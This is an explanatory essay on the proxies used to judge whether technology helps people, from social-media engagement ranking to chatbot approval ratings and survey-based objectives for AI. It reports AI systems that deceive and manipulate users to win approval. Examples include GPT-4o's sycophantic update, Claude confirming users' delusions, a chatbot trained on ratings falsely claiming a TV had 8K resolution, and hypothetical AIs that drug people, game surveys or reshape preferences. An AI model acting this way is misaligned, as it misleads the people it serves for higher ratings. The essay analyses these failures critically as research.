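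The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a unit based on how much the answers vary), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24 SD. Readers felt angrier (0.27 SD) but also slightly happier (0.12 SD). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, they rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall (0.06 SD) but its political tweets lower (−0.18 SD).

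The researchers also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, and readers felt happier. But hostility fell mainly because the feed left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. Stated preferences are therefore also an imperfect proxy, since people may ask for a feed that flatters their side. The simulation chose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so a real feed built this way might do better.

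*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) ranked posts by values that users had chosen, and the order was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement-based feeds. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed feeds for imagined people with particular values. The study concludes that ranking by stated preferences could usefully complement engagement ranking. Neither study shows that people would be better off with the feeds they ask for.

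*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports a ten-day experiment on the real feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter. After three days without changes, a browser extension spent seven days moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down some participants' feeds and adding more of them to others'. Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The first group also reported less anger (by 5.05 points out of 100) and less sadness (by 3.68) while using the site. The survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions, so the relief was probably brief.

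*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, which changed the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to either the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Two promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of them also demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from reliable sources. The remaining two replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged party stereotypes and the other with posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

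Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 SD. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X, so a platform can make its feed less divisive without losing much engagement. But participants reported a slightly worse experience of the platforms, by 0.038 SD on an index that includes whether they had made a meaningful connection with anyone. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, which they measured with the WHO-5, a set of five questions on topics such as feeling cheerful, feeling calm and waking up rested.

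Feeds could still affect well-being despite this null result. The researchers designed four of the alternatives to reduce polarisation and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. They could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their browsing, and only 3,739 people completed the final survey.

Stray and colleagues summarise other large experiments on Facebook and Instagram that reduced reshares or restored chronological order and found no effect on polarisation. This counts against the idea that heavily weighted reshares did much to change individual users' political attitudes. It is weaker evidence about the complaints from BuzzFeed and the Polish party, which concerned what publishers and politicians chose to write. An experiment that changes some users' feeds barely changes those writers' incentives.

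The null result on well-being also makes Stray's remedy harder to carry out. If ranking affects people's lives too little for a trial of this size to detect, a product team can't easily use life satisfaction to choose between two versions of an algorithm. It would have to rely on quicker measures, such as whether a post was worth someone's time, which are also proxies. A platform could detect much smaller effects by surveying millions of users, but it might have to wait months for each result.

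## User approval as a sign that a chatbot helps

Facebook had to infer from comments and reactions whether a post was good for people. Chatbot companies can ask users more directly, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under replies. A thumbs-up is probably a better proxy than a comment, since angry users rarely click it. But people usually click before they have acted on a reply, so the rating reflects how helpful they expect the reply to be.

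### From a click to a reward signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. Engineers take a model that has learned from a large amount of text and train it on examples of ideal replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's replies. Some signals concern whether a reply is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like it.

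Users don't rate the replies a chatbot writes during training, so developers have to estimate how users would have rated them. Developers commonly do this with a reward model trained on people's judgements. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) calls this a preference model. OpenAI doesn't explain exactly how it converted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into scores, but any method has to extrapolate from replies that users rated to replies they never saw.

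The weight of each signal matters as much as the signals themselves. Suppose a user asks about a plan to quit his job and sell candles, and the model writes a frank reply and a flattering one. The frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted approval, and the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 90% of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. (These numbers are invented.)

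### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI rolled out an update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not estimate how much each change contributed, so the episode is limited evidence of what ratings do on their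 own.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the sycophancy before release. The update generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compared the new version with the old one, the small number of users given the update seemed to like it.

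The A/B test was weaker evidence of helpfulness than it looked. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are similar to the data it used to train the model. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not it has become more helpful. The other measures, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, could also favour a flattering model.

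Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although they did not specifically report sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone. Managers weighed these impressions against the positive numbers and released the update because users liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

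In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not say how it would measure this or how long it would wait before asking users. In its second explanation, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B test results were good. This promise may matter more, because the testers' unease was OpenAI's only warning before the release.

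### What OpenAI says it optimises for

In August, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It also said that ChatGPT should help someone think through whether to leave a boyfriend instead of giving an answer. This goal concerns people's freedom to decide as well as their well-being.

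The company also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Returning can reflect consequences that a thumbs-up misses, since someone whose cake collapses may not ask for another recipe.

People may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because they depend on it. A woman who uses ChatGPT to prepare for a difficult talk with her sister may need it less once they are on good terms, while a man who can't choose his lunch without it will use it again tomorrow. If OpenAI rewarded its product teams for return visits, the man would look like the greater success. OpenAI writes that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and the same can be true of fewer visits.

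The company has a commercial interest in the more favourable interpretation because it hopes that people ChatGPT helps will become long-term subscribers. It described its goals as aligned with its users'. They are aligned when people subscribe because ChatGPT helps them, but the company earns the same money from people who subscribe because they depend on it.

More details of how OpenAI trained GPT-4o emerged after its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in December 2025 that he was declaring a "code red" and delaying other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). A blog post by ziyunli, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes a Wall Street Journal article on the training. According to people involved, OpenAI used comparisons between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Staff called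 the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

The Journal also reported that early versions trained heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. Users may have had good reasons to prefer them anyway, such as clearer writing or a friendlier tone. But if the report is right, GPT-4o's popularity was poor evidence that its answers had become more accurate.

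### Ratings of conversations that could disempower people

Sharma and McCain did their study at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and had access to a very large number of real conversations. They and two outside researchers looked for signs that Claude might be making people less able to see their situation clearly and act on their own values.

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. This definition is narrower than most accounts of freedom. By this definition, a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values is not disempowered, although he has few options. Nor is someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after buying a GPS, because that skill has little to do with perceiving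 the world or acting on one's values.

A transcript rarely shows a person's authentic values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation could plausibly disempower the user. They compare this to a patient's relationship with a doctor. The doctor controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about the illness, so the potential for disempowerment exists even if the doctor behaves well.

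The main sample contained 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One version of Claude removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable version rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, and looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written.

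| Kind of distortion | Example of a severe case | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

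These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The rates also vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of conversations on software, which made up about 40% of the total.

The distortions usually began with users, who asked Claude to confirm what they already believed. Claude did so emphatically, telling people who thought they were being stalked that this was "CONFIRMED". In other conversations, it wrote messages to partners and relatives, which users sent unchanged. The researchers report that some users regretted this at once, with phrases such as "it wasn't me".

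The rates are approximate. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings, but a difference of one level is enough to change a conversation from mild to moderate and get it flagged. The search for actual harm probably missed many cases, since a user who regrets a decision a month later has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

To find out whether users liked the flagged conversations, the researchers analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than the average for all rated conversations.

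The ratings also differed according to whether users had noticed the harm. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs still had above-average approval, which makes sense because someone who believes a false theory doesn't know it is false and may be grateful for the help. Approval was well below average when there were signs that a user had made an inauthentic value judgement or taken an action that did not fit their values, and users often expressed regret in these conversations.

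The ratings don't show that people preferred the disempowering replies, because they applied to whole conversations and nobody saw how the same users would have rated a different reply. Someone who has spent an evening discussing her divorce may feel more grateful than someone whose code still doesn't run, whatever the chatbot said to either of them. The researchers found the same pattern within each topic, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Some users may also want to defer to a chatbot, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

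The share of rated conversations that were flagged rose during the year, especially from about June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the kinds of people who left ratings may also have changed.

Stanford (2026) describes research, published in *Science*, in which chatbots often endorsed what people had done in personal disputes, even when it was harmful or illegal. Users became less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, but they still preferred the agreeable AI.

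### Do preference models reward disempowerment?

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model passed users' taste for disempowering replies on to a chatbot. They had a model write 3,600 conversations that might lead a chatbot to give a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to do so. Claude then wrote 32 replies to each, and another version of Claude judged which were disempowering.

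The researchers used best-of-N sampling, which keeps whichever of N replies a preference model scores highest. When N is 1 there is no selection, so the result is Claude's ordinary rate of disempowering replies. A larger N means more optimisation pressure. As N grew, the rate would rise if the preference model favoured disempowerment and fall if it penalised it.

The rate changed little. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged disempowerment. This is better than the raw ratings would suggest, and it fits OpenAI's account that other reward signals had been restraining the effect of users' approval. But it also means developers can't count on such a model to remove the problem.

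The prompts were artificial, and the judge sometimes classified similar replies differently for no apparent reason. It also sometimes treated identical advice as less disempowering if the reply added a phrase like "but you know best". A chatbot trained against this judge might therefore learn to word its advice more politely without changing the advice itself. Choosing among 32 replies also probably changes a chatbot's behavior less than full training, which can produce replies the original model would almost never write.

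### Trials of chatbots and well-being

Randomised trials can measure well-being separately from approval. The largest trial here, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes each.

Eight groups talked to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth talked to it about hobbies. The eight groups differed in whether GPT-4o had extra safety instructions, whether it was told to give actionable advice, and whether it had personal information about the user. Participants answered questions about their well-being, including mood, anxiety and depression, before the conversation, straight afterwards, and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers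 into a single score.

At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the first eight groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. More than 60% followed the advice even when it was about something consequential or hard to reverse. But the people who discussed personal problems felt slightly worse than the hobby group right after the conversation (by 0.09 on the combined score). Two to three weeks later, the two groups showed no clear difference.

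Giving GPT-4o access to participants' personal information raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Their well-being at the follow-up was also slightly higher, by 0.05, than in the groups without this access. Even so, these participants did no better than people who had chatted about hobbies.

In OpenAI's study, people who followed personal advice said it made them feel better, rating it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who didn't follow it. Their measured well-being also improved more. The same was true of people who followed advice about their hobbies, which OpenAI would have missed if it had asked only the people who received personal advice. Following any suggestion may do people good, or people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

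This trial can't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one, because every group used GPT-4o. It also covered a single conversation, and the researchers blocked the few replies that a classifier flagged as harmful. The results are therefore weak evidence about people in crisis or those who talk to a chatbot for hours each day.

Other trials are more favourable. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people were happier just after a brief conversation with a chatbot than after journaling about the same topics. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of benefits over a semester from Flourish, an app built specifically to support well-being. A chatbot can apparently make people feel better for a while, and a specialised one may do so for longer, but neither result shows that a general chatbot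 trained on approval will make people feel better.

Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied longer use in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

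On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised slightly less. Again, the study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Participants given personal topics ended up a little lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. The link was strongest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. The researchers did not assign people to different amounts of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round.

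Either explanation weakens the case for treating heavy use as a sign that a chatbot helps. Low use is not a reliable sign of well-being either. People with the expressive voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text users, yet they were less lonely and less dependent than text users after the researchers adjusted for time spent. These advantages faded among heavier users.

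Using a chatbot may also change the preferences that developers are trying to satisfy. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes another analysis of 28 days of daily ChatGPT conversations, in which people said beforehand and afterwards whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. That analysis's title gives its main conclusion, that the conversations changed people's preferences about emotional support even when they had not chosen AI. If so, approval could rise over time because the chatbot has improved or because its users have got used to it.

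### Feedback after the consequences are known

One possible fix is to ask people to rate a conversation later, when they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this might help. Someone who rates a conversation immediately has to predict, from their current beliefs, the total benefit they will get from what they do afterwards, with later benefits counting somewhat less. A chatbot can therefore earn a higher rating either by giving advice that increases this benefit or by making the person too optimistic about it.

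Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and exposing people to bad advice could harm them. Liang and colleagues instead had a language model simulate what happened next, and they showed the evaluator the outcome before asking for a rating. They call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The simulator's input leaves out what the chatbot said about the products, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating.

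In one study's main test, a chatbot advised shoppers who could not see the products' features. The researchers scored each shopper's true benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost $800 would score 0.8. When the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, the ratings rose while the true benefit fell below zero. The chatbot had learned, for instance, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

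Language models played the shoppers during training, but 200 people then tested two finished chatbots. The participants rated the service, learned whether what they had bought met their requirements, and rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, which the researchers counted as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
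| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two chatbots are almost the same, but slightly higher for the one that misled people. A company that A/B tested them on immediate approval would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

This is strong evidence for delayed feedback when a later fact shows whether the advice was good. The models were small, though, and a simulator can check whether a television has 8K resolution more easily than whether someone should have left her husband. The simulator will also have errors. Although the chatbot's persuasion can't add new ones, training may still favour advice that works only in the simulation.

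Delayed feedback also depends on people discovering their mistakes. It should catch many of the messages that Claude's users regretted sending, but it is much less likely to reveal the harm to a user who still believes, a month later, that his neighbours are spying on him and that Claude helped him see it.

Even people who judge their own lives accurately can't see what would have happened without the advice. In the UK trial, people who had followed the advice were pleased with it when asked two to three weeks later, whether it concerned their marriage or their hobby. The researchers could tell that the personal advice had no lasting advantage only because they had a comparison group. A company could run similar trials on its chatbots, but these would produce one result for each version of a model, and reinforcement learning needs a score for each reply.

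## Asking people how satisfied or free they feel

Unlike a smile or a thumbs-up on one reply, a survey can cover a person's whole life. *Freedom Is All We Need*, a post on an AI safety forum, proposes building a superintelligence's objective around a single survey question, "How free do you feel?" Its author is not a professional AI safety researcher and says the idea may be fatally flawed, but the post is more specific than most proposals of this kind and lists many of its own weaknesses. Those weaknesses matter a great deal because the author wants every superintelligent system to have this objective and to stop anyone from building one with a different objective, so people would get only one attempt at writing it.

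### Felt freedom as a summary of values

The author would rather not ask people for their values directly, because values differ, conflict and depend on context, and hardly anyone could write down a full list. But people do notice when something stops them from acting on their values. The post defines freedom as the extent to which a person can exercise their values, and conjectures that people feel freer the more they can do so.

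On this view, people feel restricted when something prevents them from doing what they want to do and physically could do. The author doesn't feel restricted by being unable to levitate, because levitation is impossible, or by being forbidden to rob the neighbours, because the author doesn't want to. People also feel less free when somebody does something to them that they don't want. The feeling of freedom would therefore combine all of a person's values, including unconscious ones, weighted by their importance to that person. The author regards this as the best available approximation and expects repeated surveys to pick up changes in people's values.

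Each person would have a score between 0 and 1, and the AI would maximise the total, with older people's scores counting for more up to a certain age. People might also divide 100 points among their values, to show the AI what to work on. The AI would have to answer questions truthfully and protect the survey from bribery and coercion. It could not harm people or separate loved ones without consent, however much this would raise the total. If it couldn't avoid lowering someone's score, it would have to raise other people's by some multiple of the loss.

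The conjecture is plausible for someone who knows what they could be doing. But the author's examples also suggest two ways to raise the score without helping anyone. People stop feeling restricted if they no longer want to do something, or if they believe it is impossible. For example, patients would not feel denied a treatment if an AI kept them from hearing about it.

### Drugs, votes and conflicting wishes

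The author worries that an AI might give people drugs or brain implants that make them feel free, or simply persuade them that they are. The honesty rule is meant to prevent this. If people asked whether the AI was drugging them, it would have to admit it, and their scores would drop. This only works for people who think to ask and who mind the answer, and a drug that makes people feel free may stop them from suspecting the AI or minding what it did.

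The AI might also tamper with the survey to improve the results without changing how people feel. To protect the survey, the post suggests a score of zero for anyone who doesn't take part or who answers under coercion. The AI would then gain nothing by keeping discontented people away. But someone who feels free and doesn't want to answer surveys would count as completely unfree, so the AI would have a reason to press them to take part by any means short of coercion.

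One commenter objects that people's freedoms conflict, since one person may want a future that another wants to prevent. The author replies that the AI would look for compromises, perhaps fulfilling 70% of each person's values at first, then 75%, then 80%. This answer is reasonable for neighbours who disagree about loud music, but less convincing if they disagree about whether to dam the valley or leave it alone.

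The commenter also imagines someone who strongly wants something on Monday and wants to be rid of its consequences on Tuesday. The AI could give him more help because he keeps feeling restricted, or less because helping him achieves so little. The author says less, at least until the person becomes more consistent, because the AI should work where its help achieves the most. That follows from maximising a total score, but the same rule would direct help away from anyone whose score is hard to raise, such as a person with severe depression.

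Finally, the commenter worries that people asked how free they feel may instead report how satisfied they are. The author accepts this and adds that words change meaning over time, as "liberal" has. If the commenter is right, the proposal amounts to maximising life satisfaction, which economists have studied for much longer.

### Sums, means and years of life

Any survey-based objective needs a rule for combining people's answers. Suppose three people have scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The sum is 2.1 and the mean is 0.7. If the third person dies, the sum falls to 1.8 but the mean rises to 0.9. An AI that maximised the mean would have a reason not to cure the third person of a fatal disease, which is why the author leans towards the sum. The median, or middle score, is 0.9 whether the third person lives or dies, so an AI that maximised it would have no reason to prefer either outcome.

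The sum has the opposite fault, because an AI can raise it by adding people. Ten people at 0.3 have a higher total than three people at 0.9. The author therefore wants to adjust the sum for population, so that a population 50% larger needs a total 50% higher to stay level. But this brings back the problem with the mean, because a sum adjusted in proportion to population always gives the same ranking as the mean. When the third person dies, the total needed to stay level falls by a third, from 2.1 to 1.4. The two survivors have 1.8, so the death counts as an improvement. The author notices this problem for births, where the AI would encourage a birth only if it expected the child to score above average.

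Economists have a similar measure, the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, note that economists have studied life satisfaction scales for over fifty years and that the scales now inform government policy, as in the UK Treasury's 2021 guidance on appraising projects. Curing a woman of a fatal illness so that she lives another twenty years with a score of 3 adds 60 WELLBYs, so an AI maximising WELLBYs would have a reason to cure her.

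It would have just as much reason to raise sixty other people from 7 to 8 for a year, since that is also worth 60 WELLBYs. In WELLBYs, a year at 0 is also worth no more than a year of being dead, although people who answer 0 may not mean that, and a rise from 3 to 4 counts the same as a rise from 8 to 9.

### Whether equal steps mean equal differences

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that survey answers can't support this last assumption. The answers have an order but no fixed distances between them. Suppose a survey offers 1 for "not too happy", 2 for "pretty happy" and 3 for "very happy". Half of group A answer 1 and half answer 3, while everyone in group B answers 2.

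| Happiness assigned to the three answers | Average of group A | Average of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (equal steps) | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4 (top stretched) | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0, 2, 3 (bottom stretched) | 1.5 | 2 |

Group A is happier if "very happy" people are much happier than everyone else, but group B is happier if "not too happy" people are much less happy than everyone else. All three rows keep the answers in the same order, so we can't use the survey to choose between them.

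People who give the same answer may also differ in how happy they are, and Bond told Purdue University (2019) that these surveys can't measure those differences. Given this, the answers prove that one group is happier on average only under strict conditions. On a three-point scale, nobody in the happier group can give the lowest answer, and nobody in the other group can give the highest. The share of the happier group giving the highest answer must also be at least as large as the share of the other group giving the middle answer. None of the comparisons Bond and Lang examined met these conditions.

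Economists often deal with this by assuming that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. In an empirical appendix, also called *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2018), Bond and Lang explain that this settles the ranking only if both curves are exactly equally wide. Suppose the first group has mean μ₁ and variance σ₁² (a measure of spread), and the second has μ₂ and σ₂². We can stretch the top of the scale by replacing each level of happiness h with exp(ch), where a larger c means more stretching. A group's average then becomes exp(cμ + c²σ²/2), so groups with more spread gain more from the stretch. The two groups change places at

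c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²).

With invented means of 0.6 and 0.5 and variances of 1 and 1.2, this happens at c = 1. Happiness would then be less skewed than American incomes, Bond and Lang's reference point. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger variance, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the ranking instead.

Bond and Lang used such stretches to reverse nine well-known findings, on subjects including marriage, children and disability. One was the Easterlin paradox, the observation that people may not become happier as their country grows richer. In American surveys from 1973 to 2006, average happiness was slightly lower when income per head was higher, but happiness was also more evenly spread. Stretching the bottom of the scale gives more weight to having fewer very unhappy people, and once c passes 0.68 the link between income and happiness becomes positive.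 The positive link becomes statistically significant at the 5% level only with a much stronger stretch, when c reaches 2.25.

Wherever the data allowed, they also tested whether different groups report their happiness in the same way, and rejected this every time. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales* lists reporting in the same way as one of four conditions for comparing people's answers as quantities. The other three are that people feel happiness in units, that equal steps on the scale represent equal changes, and that each person uses the scale in the same way over time.

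### How much stretching real data would need

Bond and Lang's critics reply that a reversal matters only if people might plausibly use the scale the way it requires. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, argue that people space their answers roughly equally. In German data, they found that reversals were impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic variables.

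Kaiser and Lepinteur tested this more broadly. They measure how uneven the steps on a scale are by their standard deviation, divided by the largest standard deviation possible. The result, C, is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when one step takes up the whole scale. Both stretched rows in the table have a C of one third, because one step is twice as long as the other. (Groups A and B start level, so even a tiny stretch would separate them. Most real comparisons start with a gap.)

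In their experiments, many people used scales in equal or nearly equal steps, and very uneven use was rare. They then reproduced 73 economics papers on well-being, with more than 28,000 estimates. Plausible stretching could reverse about 25% of the results, and unlimited stretching about 60%. About 95% of the estimates originally significant at the 0.1% level stayed significant at the 5% level under any stretching. An earlier version, *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), shows that some findings are much easier to reverse than others. In one set of estimates, a difference between women and men reversed at a stretch of 0.15, while the benefit of having a partner reversed only at 0.856. In another paper, no stretching could reverse the link between higher unemployment rates and lower well-being.

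These results answer much of Bond and Lang's objection when the question is whether something is good or bad for people. They help less with an AI's decisions, which also depend on the size of the effect. Choosing between saving one person's job and giving forty people a pay rise, for example, requires knowing how the effect of unemployment compares with that of income. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that this ratio can change substantially even under plausible stretching of the response scale. An AI that maximised WELLBYs would still act on the ratio calculated by treating the scale's steps as equal.

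Stretching the scale doesn't change which of two groups has the higher median, so some economists recommend comparing medians instead. An AI that did this would avoid the problem of distances, but only by ignoring people like the one with a score of 0.3.

### Contentment that has adapted to circumstances

Even if everyone used the same scale in equal steps, people could still be satisfied with very little. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated adaptive preferences with Aesop's fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen argued that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often learn to want only what they can get, so their contentment is poor evidence that their lives are going well.

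People can report feeling less free even when, on most accounts of freedom, they have gained some. For example, a woman whose family never let her study or work might have long since stopped wanting to, and say she feels free at 9 out of 10. If an AI then helps her attend an evening class, she may discover that she is good at chemistry and that most jobs in it are closed to her, and lower her answer to 6.

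The forum post's restrictions make this worse. They let the AI lower someone's score only if other people gain several times as much, so a rule meant to protect her would discourage the AI from offering her the class. Life satisfaction scores have the same weakness, because she may also be less satisfied after learning what she has missed.

Not all adaptation is a reason for concern. A pianist who loses the use of a hand may come to love teaching as much as he once loved performing, and dismissing his satisfaction because it began with an injury would be strange. He and the woman might both answer 9, so someone would have to find out how their wishes changed and what else they could have done to tell their cases apart.

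### Changing the person who answers

An AI could also deliberately change what people want, as circumstances did in these two cases. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It therefore ignores her first request, and Alice ends up truly satisfied, so a life-satisfaction survey would record this as a success.

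To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the standard mathematical model of an AI's decisions. Their model includes the state of the world and the person's cognitive state, which is whatever affects how the person judges the AI's actions, such as beliefs, wishes and emotions. The AI's actions can change both states.

In their simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out hating the idea and rates the first exposure −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time of each exposure will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

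*Freedom Is All We Need* adds up ratings in the same way, because each survey records how people feel at that moment. The author likes this feature because it lets people change their minds, but it also rewards an AI for influencing them to give higher ratings. Long-term planning increases the danger, and the post's author expects a superintelligence to plan over centuries. Carroll and colleagues analyze a simple class of cases in which the influence is permanent. They prove that an AI that plans far enough ahead will always choose to influence a person if that person's average rating afterward would be higher than it could ever be without the influence.

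One possible remedy is to let a different version of the person do the judging, but Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for doing this and find a problem with each.

| Whose judgement the AI tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores any objections they had earlier |
| The person at the start | Can hold them to wishes they would have outgrown |
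| The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping them change for the better |
| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves their natural development unchanged | May leave the AI almost nothing it can do |
| The person at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Allows influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| One version chosen as the authority | Somebody has to choose it |
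| Every version they could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the AI | Often permits only doing nothing |

The last rule is the safest, and it would stop the AI from converting Bob. But it might also stop a therapy chatbot from helping a patient out of a belief he now holds dear, because one version of him would object. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's case can be retold, with the same numbers, so that the influence seems welcome. The mathematics therefore can't determine which influence is legitimate. Their deliberately simple examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would.

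Researchers can test how much an AI could change people's answers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

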